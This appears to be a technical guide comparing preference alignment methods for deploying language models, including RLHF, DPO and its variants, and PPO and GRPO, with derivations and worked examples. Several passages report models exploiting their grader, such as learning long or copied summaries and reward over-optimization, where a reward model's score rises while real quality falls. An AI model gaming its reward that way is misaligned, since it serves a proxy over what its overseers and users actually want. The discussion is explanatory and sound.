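# Choosing a preference alignment method for a deployment: criteria and trade-offs

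## What preference alignment does and what has to be decided

Preference alignment trains or steers a language model toward responses that people, or graders standing in for them, judge better. It comes after the model has learned to write, and it relies mostly on judgments about responses, whereas most machine learning relies on correct answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in 2022. A team deploying a model can now choose from many other methods, which differ in what they need, what they cost and how they fail.

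### What pretraining and imitation leave undone

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can reproduce many facts but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same kind of base model, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

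A pretrained model's rambling is easier to fix than its tendency to reproduce the flaws in its training text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of human text would repeat it in half of its answers, but a good assistant should know that the misconception exists and never assert it. Code presents the same problem, because the training text contains far more mediocre code than excellent code.

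Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first fix. The team collects example responses (for about 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case) and trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. This teaches the model to answer prompts. But SFT only raises the probability of each token in the examples, and as Lambert points out, it doesn't teach the model which responses to avoid. The model also learns the faults of whoever wrote the examples.

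Feedback on whole responses avoids some of these problems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, which they considered only a rough proxy for quality. They then trained some of them further on people's comparisons between summaries. According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons beat a 12-billion-parameter model that only imitated. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human originals 70% of the time. That fell to 65% after a correction for length, because the labelers liked long summaries and the model had learned to write them. In Ouyang and colleagues' test of InstructGPT, labelers also preferred its output to that of the SFT-only model about 73% of the time. Neither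 project shows whether comparisons are better value for money, because OpenAI did not test the effect of spending the same budget on high-quality examples to imitate.

### Why comparisons

A program can check the answer to a question like who was president in 2006. Lambert contrasts this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. Neither poem is the correct one, but a reader can still pick between them. The same is true of much of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation, a tactful refusal, or a summary that keeps the right things. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert-written examples. A comparison is usually recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The chosen response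 isn't necessarily correct, and sometimes both are wrong.

Comparisons are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Comparisons also capture what the labelers like, which may not be what the team wants. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers who were told to check summaries for accuracy favored sentences copied straight from the source, so the model learned to copy. No choice of algorithm would have fixed that. Whichever method is used, someone first has to decide what good behavior is and whose judgment counts.

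### The two formulas

A comparison is a choice between two things, while most training methods need a number to push on. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

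P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so they stay the same if every response to a prompt gets 10 more points, and a reward of 4 means nothing without another reward to compare it with.

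To use the formula, a team trains a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single score. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. In a cross-validation experiment, their reward models predicted the choices of labelers from the training group 72% of the time and those of new labelers 70% of the time, about as often as one labeler agreed with another.

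Giving each response a single score is a strong assumption. It implies that preferences are consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that real preferences are sometimes circular, because people judge different pairs on different qualities. A single score also averages over people who disagree. If half of a product's users want terse answers and half want thorough ones, the fitted rewards come out nearly equal, exactly as they would if nobody cared. A single score is a good enough approximation for most deployments, but when users fall into distinct camps, a team can't see that from the fitted rewards.

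The second formula says what to do with the reward. Call the model in training the policy, π, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Call a frozen copy from before alignment, usually the SFT model, the reference model, π_ref. The standard objective is then:

maximize over π: E r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from the training set. Maximizing this term alone would drive the policy to give only the top-scoring response to each prompt. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. A response that the policy is ten times as likely to give as the reference model contributes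 log 10, or about 2.3, to that average. With β at 0.1, the response needs an extra 0.23 of reward to offset the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing movement away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. The penalty also preserves variety in the responses. OpenAI tested the first reason in the summarization project by training policies with different values of β and asking labelers to judge the results. Optimizing harder against the reward model improved the summaries at first, then made them worse. This is called reward over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

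The parameter β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving away from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. The policy that solves the objective exactly multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) derives its training rule from this fact. If one response scores one reward point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and a setting copied from someone else's recipe may be far too weak or too strong for a different grader.

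### Where the responses come from

A grader is anything that scores a response during training. It can be a reward model, a fixed rule, a test suite for code, or another language model with a written rubric. Some methods use a grader throughout training, while others use only judgments recorded beforehand.

An offline method trains on a fixed set of stored responses. An online method trains on responses sampled from the current policy during training, so something has to score each new batch. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, responses from outside can show the model behavior it would not reliably produce by itself, while fresh responses from the model let training correct the mistakes it actually makes. They use "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe who produced the responses, and "offline" and "online" to describe whether the dataset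 is fixed. Offline training usually uses off-policy data, and online training usually uses on-policy data. But if a team samples responses from its own model, has people label them, and then trains on the resulting file, the method is offline even though the data came from the model itself.

Cost often determines the choice of method. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system that writes businesses' replies to customer reviews. Collecting new judgments from users during training was too expensive, so the developers built preference pairs from historical reviews and replies. But the old replies were not especially good, and standard offline methods kept the model too close to them, so the developers loosened that constraint.

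Preference alignment is usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate depends on the model being compared against. InstructGPT's largest model won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3 and 71% against the same GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, so a well-made prompt closed a good part of the gap without any training.

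### What a deployment fixes in advance

Published guides tend to compare methods from the trainer's side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists eleven methods by number of models, data, computation and training stability. Raheja and Pochhi's guide adds situations such as biased data or concerns about long-winded answers. Neither has an entry for who controls the weights, what the consequences of a bad response are, or how soon the desired behavior will change. A deploying team usually knows these things before it looks at any algorithm, and they can rule out more options than the merits of the algorithms do.

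The choice of method depends first on whether the team has access to the model's weights. A team that has them can in principle use any method. It can also train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main weights stay frozen, and one base model can serve several purposes with different adapters. A team that rents a model through a provider's interface can train only in the ways the provider offers, and may be limited to prompts, filters and picking the best of several responses. Lambert warns that heavily aligned models can be hard to change, for instance to stop them refusing harmless requests, and often prefers to start from a base model for that kind of work.

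Next, the team has to establish what feedback it has or can afford. A product with a thumbs-up button collects single responses marked good or bad. A coding tool may have test suites. A new product may have no feedback. Buying human comparisons is slow. Lambert describes a smaller contract, at around $500,000, as taking six weeks to deliver, with much of the early data wasted while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want. Many new teams instead have a language model judge responses.

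Available computation and staff expertise also limit the choice. In 2020, OpenAI used about 320 GPU-days to train the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model with reinforcement learning. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but an online training run still needs someone who can tell whether it is working properly, and a small product team may not have such a person.

How much harm a bad response does depends more on how it is used than on the model. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because labelers had to guess too much about how the outputs would be used. Toxic sentences are harmful from a customer chatbot but useful as training data for a toxicity filter. The deploying team doesn't have to guess, because it knows the use. If an editor reads every draft, higher average quality may be all that matters. If the model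 answers questions about drug doses, one bad answer in ten thousand matters a lot but barely changes a win rate.

The last consideration is how often the desired behavior will change. A tone of voice may stay the same for years, while a refund policy may change next month. Training puts behavior into the model's weights, so changing it means training and testing again. An instruction in a prompt takes a minute to edit, though the model may follow it less reliably.

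Practitioners still disagree about where to start, and they hold four main positions. The first is to train on stored preferences with DPO or a related method, because this gets most of the benefit for a fraction of the work. The second is to use reinforcement learning with an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, because a model improves most when it tries responses and a grader scores them. The third is to leave the weights alone and steer the model at run time with instructions, filters and selection among several responses, because these are quick to apply and reverse. The fourth, which Zhao and colleagues also favor, is to combine methods in sequence, using each stage for what it does best.

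## The case for training directly on stored preferences

Advocates of this approach think a team should collect preference pairs, store them and train on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, made this practical. It rearranges the exact solution to the standard objective into a loss that needs only the stored pairs.

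### From the objective to a loss

For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty in the standard objective are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

maximize over π: E [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization:

minimize over π: E [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now take the reference model's probability for every possible response, multiply each one by exp(r/β), and add up the results. The total is the partition function, Z(x). Dividing each product by Z(x) gives probabilities that sum to one:

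π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

With this definition, the expression to minimize becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, so changing the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

That doesn't yet help in practice, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible responses of exactly 50 tokens. Reinforcement learning gets around the sum by sampling responses and moving the policy toward those that score well. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

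r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This leaves the probability of a labeler's choice written in terms of two language models, π* and π_ref. The last step is to put the policy in training where π* stands and make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as one would when training a reward model. The loss for one pair is:

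loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

Every probability here is conditional on the prompt. A response's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.

The gradient of this loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Each pair's push is weighted by σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), which is one half at the start of training. The weight approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly by a wide margin, and 0 for pairs they rank correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's text could degenerate.

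### One pair worked through

Suppose β is 0.1. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so even ordinary responses have large negative values.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy after training | −42 | −45 |
| Change | −2 | −7 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.7 |

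Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted chance that the labeler picks the chosen response is 50%, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the margin between the implicit rewards is −0.2 − (−0.7) = 0.5. The predicted chance is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

As the team wanted, the trained policy is about 20 times as likely to give the chosen response as the rejected one, whereas the reference model was about 7 times as likely to give the rejected one. But the chosen response is also about 7 times less likely than it was before training. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, a policy with log-probabilities of −38 and −41 would have exactly the same loss, even though its chosen response would have become more likely. In the worked pair, both responses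 lost probability to other responses, which no labeler has judged. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is one of the main ways DPO training goes wrong.

### Why its advocates prefer it

The first argument for DPO is that a team can read the file of preference pairs before training starts. It can count how often the longer response is the chosen one, remove the work of a labeler who misread the instructions, and look for private information. A careful reader could also find a habit like the one OpenAI's labelers fell into in 2019, when they rewarded copied sentences. If the model later behaves oddly, the team can search the same file for pairs that might have caused this. In online training, much of the text that the model learns from doesn't exist until the run is under way. But the file only records the feedback, and as the worked pair shows, a team can't tell from auditing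 it where the displaced probability will go.

A run on fixed data is also easy to repeat. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, showed this by accident when a bug made the data loader ignore the random seed, and supervised and preference-training runs that should have varied came out identical. With the bug fixed, two DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, differing only in their seeds, had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in accuracy on grade-school math problems. So a team that saves its seed and settings should be able to reproduce its model closely, but it can't judge a change to the data from one run of each version.

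DPO is simple to implement. Training involves the policy and a frozen reference model, while PPO also needs a reward model and a value model. The loss takes about half a dozen lines of Python in Rafailov and colleagues' published code. Their default settings were a β of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs, and they raised β to 0.5 for summarization but did not tune it seriously. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable to train.

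Finally, the model doesn't generate responses during training. It only assigns probabilities to stored responses, and it can process all the tokens of a stored response at once, whereas it must generate a new response one token at a time. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) name sampling as the main reason RLHF is slow. Because the stored responses never change, a team can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save them, and unload that model before training begins.

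Rafailov and colleagues' results are good evidence that DPO can do the job with little tuning, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-run PPO. They had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and DPO's won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO.

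DPO is simple enough for a provider to offer as a service, and OpenAI has done so. Customers upload preference pairs and either choose a β between 0 and 2 or let the platform choose it. OpenAI recommends running SFT on the preferred responses first. However, it is closing its fine-tuning platform. New users are no longer accepted, existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, and each tuned model goes offline when its base model does. A team that chooses DPO because its runs are repeatable should therefore train on weights it holds, since it can't repeat a run on a service that has closed.

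### Whether the reward model has really gone

Critics object that DPO only appears to avoid reward modelling. Rafailov and colleagues would agree with much of this, since their paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. It rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it averages over users who disagree, just as a separate reward model would.

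The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every set of interchangeable rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference model gives every response some probability.

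DPO removes the separate reward model and the search for a policy that scores well on it. In the two-stage approach, a team can fit a poor reward model or fail to optimize the policy against a good one. DPO fits the reward and finds the best policy for it in a single step. The published code also returns the implicit reward along with the loss, so a team can check how often the chosen response gets the higher reward on held-out pairs.

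A more serious form of the objection is that the separate reward model helps keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that reward models in practice underfit their data. If every labeler prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with an infinite gap between their rewards. A real reward model learns only a modest gap, which keeps the policy trained on it closer to the reference model. DPO loses this unintended restraint. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy before it gets there. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF also applies only to their optima, and a small set of pairs may provide very little information about most of the responses a model could give.

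The critics are right that DPO still involves a reward model. This matters little to a team that chose DPO to avoid building and running a reinforcement learning pipeline, because DPO does remove that pipeline. The lack of a limit on how far training can push the model is a drawback, and it prompted the first of the well-known changes to the loss.

### Four changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO. Li trained 19 of them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found none significantly better than the original at math problems, so a team has little reason to pick one just in the hope of higher quality. A better reason is that its data or hardware doesn't suit plain DPO.

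**IPO (identity preference optimization)** is for labels that nearly always agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it around the problem of infinite gaps, which is more common than it sounds. Most datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks certain. Even with three labelers, if 80% of people prefer A to B, all three will pick A about half of the time. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one:

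loss = ( log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ has the same role as β. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap reaches a target, which is 5 when τ is 0.1, and rises if the gap grows further. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the usual KL-regularized objective with a different reward, the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same description but allows any fixed policy in place of the reference model. Because the reward is a probability, it can't exceed 1.

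DPO and IPO behave differently when there are only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, and everyone prefers the first. DPO learns to give the first response 100% of the time, whatever the value of β. With IPO, the result depends on τ, and the model gives the first response 62% of the time when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible responses, and they acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the damage with DPO. IPO makes most sense when the labels come from a consistent source, such as a formatting rule or one judge model that applies a fixed rubric.

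**KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization)** is for single ratings, such as the clicks on a thumbs-up button. DPO can't use these directly, because with only one response to a prompt there is nothing for the partition function to cancel against. Ethayarajh and colleagues borrowed a different baseline from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Writing s for log(π/π_ref), the losses are:

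good response: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(s − z₀) ) ]

bad response: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − s) ) ]

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A good response lowers the loss only if its log-ratio rises above that baseline, so a change that shifts the whole distribution does not help. Measuring z₀ exactly would require sampling. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and use zero if the average is negative.

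Most products collect unequal numbers of good and bad responses, and KTO can compensate through the weights λ_D (for good responses) and λ_U (for bad ones). Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight on good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, each good response would count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one. When avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving bad responses more total weight than good ones. In one test they discarded up to 90% of the good responses in the training data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and KTO still did better than DPO.

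KTO's gradient fades for responses whose implicit reward is already very high or very low. This protects it from mislabeled examples, but it can also prevent the model from learning difficult ones. A lower β and more passes over the data help. Some thumbs-down clicks mean that the question was hard or the user was in a bad mood, and no loss function can distinguish these from clicks on bad responses without a second response to the same prompt.

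**SimPO (simple preference optimization)** is for teams without the memory for a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ )

The bars stand for length in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. Meng and colleagues also wanted to fix a mismatch in DPO. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −41 and −36. DPO's margin is again 0.5, although the model still strongly favors the rejected response. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. SimPO must divide by length, because without that step the model produced long,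 repetitive text.

Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the saving may not be enough reason to choose SimPO over DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of a second copy of the weights. When Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation. They note that DPO could match the memory figure by running the reference model separately. SimPO also has no term that ties the policy to its starting point. With careful tuning, Meng and colleagues saw no collapse, which they attribute to a small learning rate and varied data. But they acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse. A team that can store the reference log-probabilities in advance has little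 reason to accept that risk to save memory.

**ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization)** combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model only on the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset and tracked the rejected ones as well. Both became more likely, because SFT teaches the general style of the dialogue and contains nothing to discourage the bad examples. ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

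loss = SFT loss on the chosen response + λ · ( −log σ( log[ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] ) )

The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The weight λ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. ORPO needs no reference model and can start from a base model that has had no SFT, so it suits a team with a base model, one set of pairs and time for one training run. But the SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so they have to be good in themselves, not just better than the rejected ones. Meng and colleagues also got better results when they started ORPO from a model that had already had SFT, which weakens the case for a single stage.

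The worked pair shows how differently these losses treat the same change. The figures below assume that both responses are 20 tokens long and that KTO's z₀ is zero.

| Loss and settings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | 25 | 0 |
| KTO, chosen response (β = 0.1, λ_D = 1) | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| KTO, rejected response (β = 0.1, λ_U = 1) | 0.500 | 0.332 |
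| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 0.5) | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| ORPO (λ = 0.1) | 2.08 | 2.16 |

The gap between the two log-ratios is exactly 5, which is IPO's target, so IPO would stop there, while DPO and SimPO would keep widening the gap. ORPO's loss has gone up because its SFT term penalizes the drop in the chosen response's probability. KTO's loss for the chosen response has also gone up, though its total loss for the two responses has fallen. If a team's chosen responses are excellent and it wants the model to keep producing them, the SFT penalty is a reason to use ORPO or to add an SFT term to DPO.

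### One round or several

One-off DPO trains on a fixed file of preference pairs, ideally with responses written by the reference model itself. If the pairs come from a public dataset, another model probably wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the chosen responses in that case, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data. Even when the responses are the model's own, the policy changes during training, so by the end the pairs may compare responses it would hardly ever give.

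Iterative DPO deals with this by repeating the procedure. In each round, the team samples several responses to each prompt from the current model, has people or a grader compare them, and trains with DPO on the new pairs. Meng and colleagues ran a single round of this kind in some of their experiments, drawing five responses per prompt, scoring them with a ranking model, and keeping the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Raheja and Pochhi describe the repeated version as turning DPO into an online algorithm, although the data stays fixed within each round.

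The team also has to decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. If it keeps the original, β limits how far the policy can move in total. If it switches to the latest policy each time and leaves β unchanged, β limits only the movement within each round, so the overall constraint loosens with every round. For example, if the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and five rounds produce the same policy as a single round with one fifth of the β.

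Repeated rounds give up some of DPO's advantages. The team has to sample from the model again, though only between training runs, and audit a new preference file each round. If a reward model labels the samples, the team has reintroduced the component it set out to avoid, along with the risk of over-optimizing against it. If people label them, the rounds can follow the product's releases, with ratings of one version used to train the next.

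## The case for a reward signal and reinforcement learning

Iterative DPO collects new responses between training runs, while advocates of reinforcement learning would collect and grade them continuously. The model writes a small batch of responses, a grader scores them, the weights change slightly, and the updated model writes the next batch. Most of the team's effort then goes into the grader.

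The best argument for using a reward signal and reinforcement learning is that a grader can score any number of new responses, whereas a preference pair covers only two. A team can pay for human judgments once, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score millions of responses that no labeler has read. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model and reinforcement learning can together lead a model to good responses that aren't in its SFT data.

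The objective is also explicit, so the team can revise it. If users complain about long answers, the team can give brevity more weight in the grader and train again, whereas with DPO it would have to relabel its preference pairs.

Finally, the model learns from its own current mistakes. DPO can move probability to responses that no labeler has judged, whereas in online training, any response that gains much probability is soon sampled and scored by the grader. Whether this produces a better model in practice depends partly on the task.

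All three arguments assume that the grader is right. Reinforcement learning is very good at raising a score, even when the score measures the wrong thing.

### The loop

1. Fit a reward model to human judgments, or write some other grader.
2. Sample one or more responses from the current policy for each prompt in a batch.
3. Score each response. Many systems also subtract the KL penalty here, so that the reward becomes R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).
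4. Turn the rewards into advantages. A response's advantage is how much better it did than expected for that prompt.
5. Update the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
6. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

Small details in this loop can spoil a run. Teams usually cap response length to save computation, but a reward model gives unpredictable scores to text cut off mid-sentence. Lambert advises scoring only responses that end naturally and giving the others a fixed penalty.

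Most of the well-known algorithms differ in how they carry out steps 4 and 5.

### REINFORCE with a baseline

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest of them. For each sampled response, it changes the weights in proportion to:

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction to move the weights to make response y more likely. The number b is the baseline, and R − b is the advantage. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

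Without a baseline, and with rewards between 0 and 1, training would try to raise the probability of every sampled response that scored above zero, even a bad one. Good responses would still gain probability over bad ones in the long run because they are reinforced more strongly. But with only a few samples per prompt, the result would depend heavily on which responses were sampled. With a baseline of 0.5, a response that scores 0.6 is reinforced slightly, and one that scores 0.3 is discouraged more strongly.

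Subtracting a baseline b makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so any increase in one response's probability must be matched by an equal total decrease in the others. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any b that does not depend on the response.

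A running average of past rewards can serve as the baseline, but it doesn't adjust for some prompts being harder than others. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the others. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3. The second has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3.

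### What PPO adds

The first of PPO's two additions to REINFORCE is a value model, usually another copy of the language model with an output that predicts the final reward from the response so far. In the simplest version, each token's advantage is the response's final reward minus the value model's prediction just before that token. Suppose a correct solution to a math problem earns a reward of 1. If the prediction was 0.4 before the decisive step and 0.9 after it, the decisive step gets an advantage of 0.6 and the routine algebra that follows gets 0.1. REINFORCE would give every token in the response the same credit.

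The second addition is clipping. Sampling is slow, so teams commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. It maximizes:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

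Here A is the token's advantage, and clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when the model generated it. PPO stops raising the probability once it passes 12% if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it falls below 8% if the advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, PPO still applies the full correction.

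Clipping limits the change from a single batch, whereas the KL penalty limits the change over the whole run.

### What GRPO removes

GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced it, explains in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the value model is typically as large as the policy, and that GRPO estimates the baseline from a group of responses instead. The advantage of response i is:

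A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses to one prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, because each reward is 0.5 from the mean. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The table compares this group with three others.

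| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.005 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

The last row matters when a grader gives fractional scores. A difference of one hundredth of a point, which may be just noise in the grader, produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would shrink those advantages to ±0.005. But as Lambert notes, this also gives less weight to hard prompts where only one response in the group succeeds, and those may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

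When all the rewards are equal, every reward matches the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. The scores then have no effect on the weights, whether all the responses were excellent or all were terrible, because nothing in the group shows which response to prefer.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They proved that its update for a prompt, before clipping and the KL penalty, equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. If k of G responses are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which peaks at 0.5 when half are right and is zero when all are right or all are wrong.

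If the model succeeds at a prompt with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this chance is under 1% when p is 50% but 66% when p is 5%. On Big-Math, a dataset of about 216,000 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards and so provide no learning signal.

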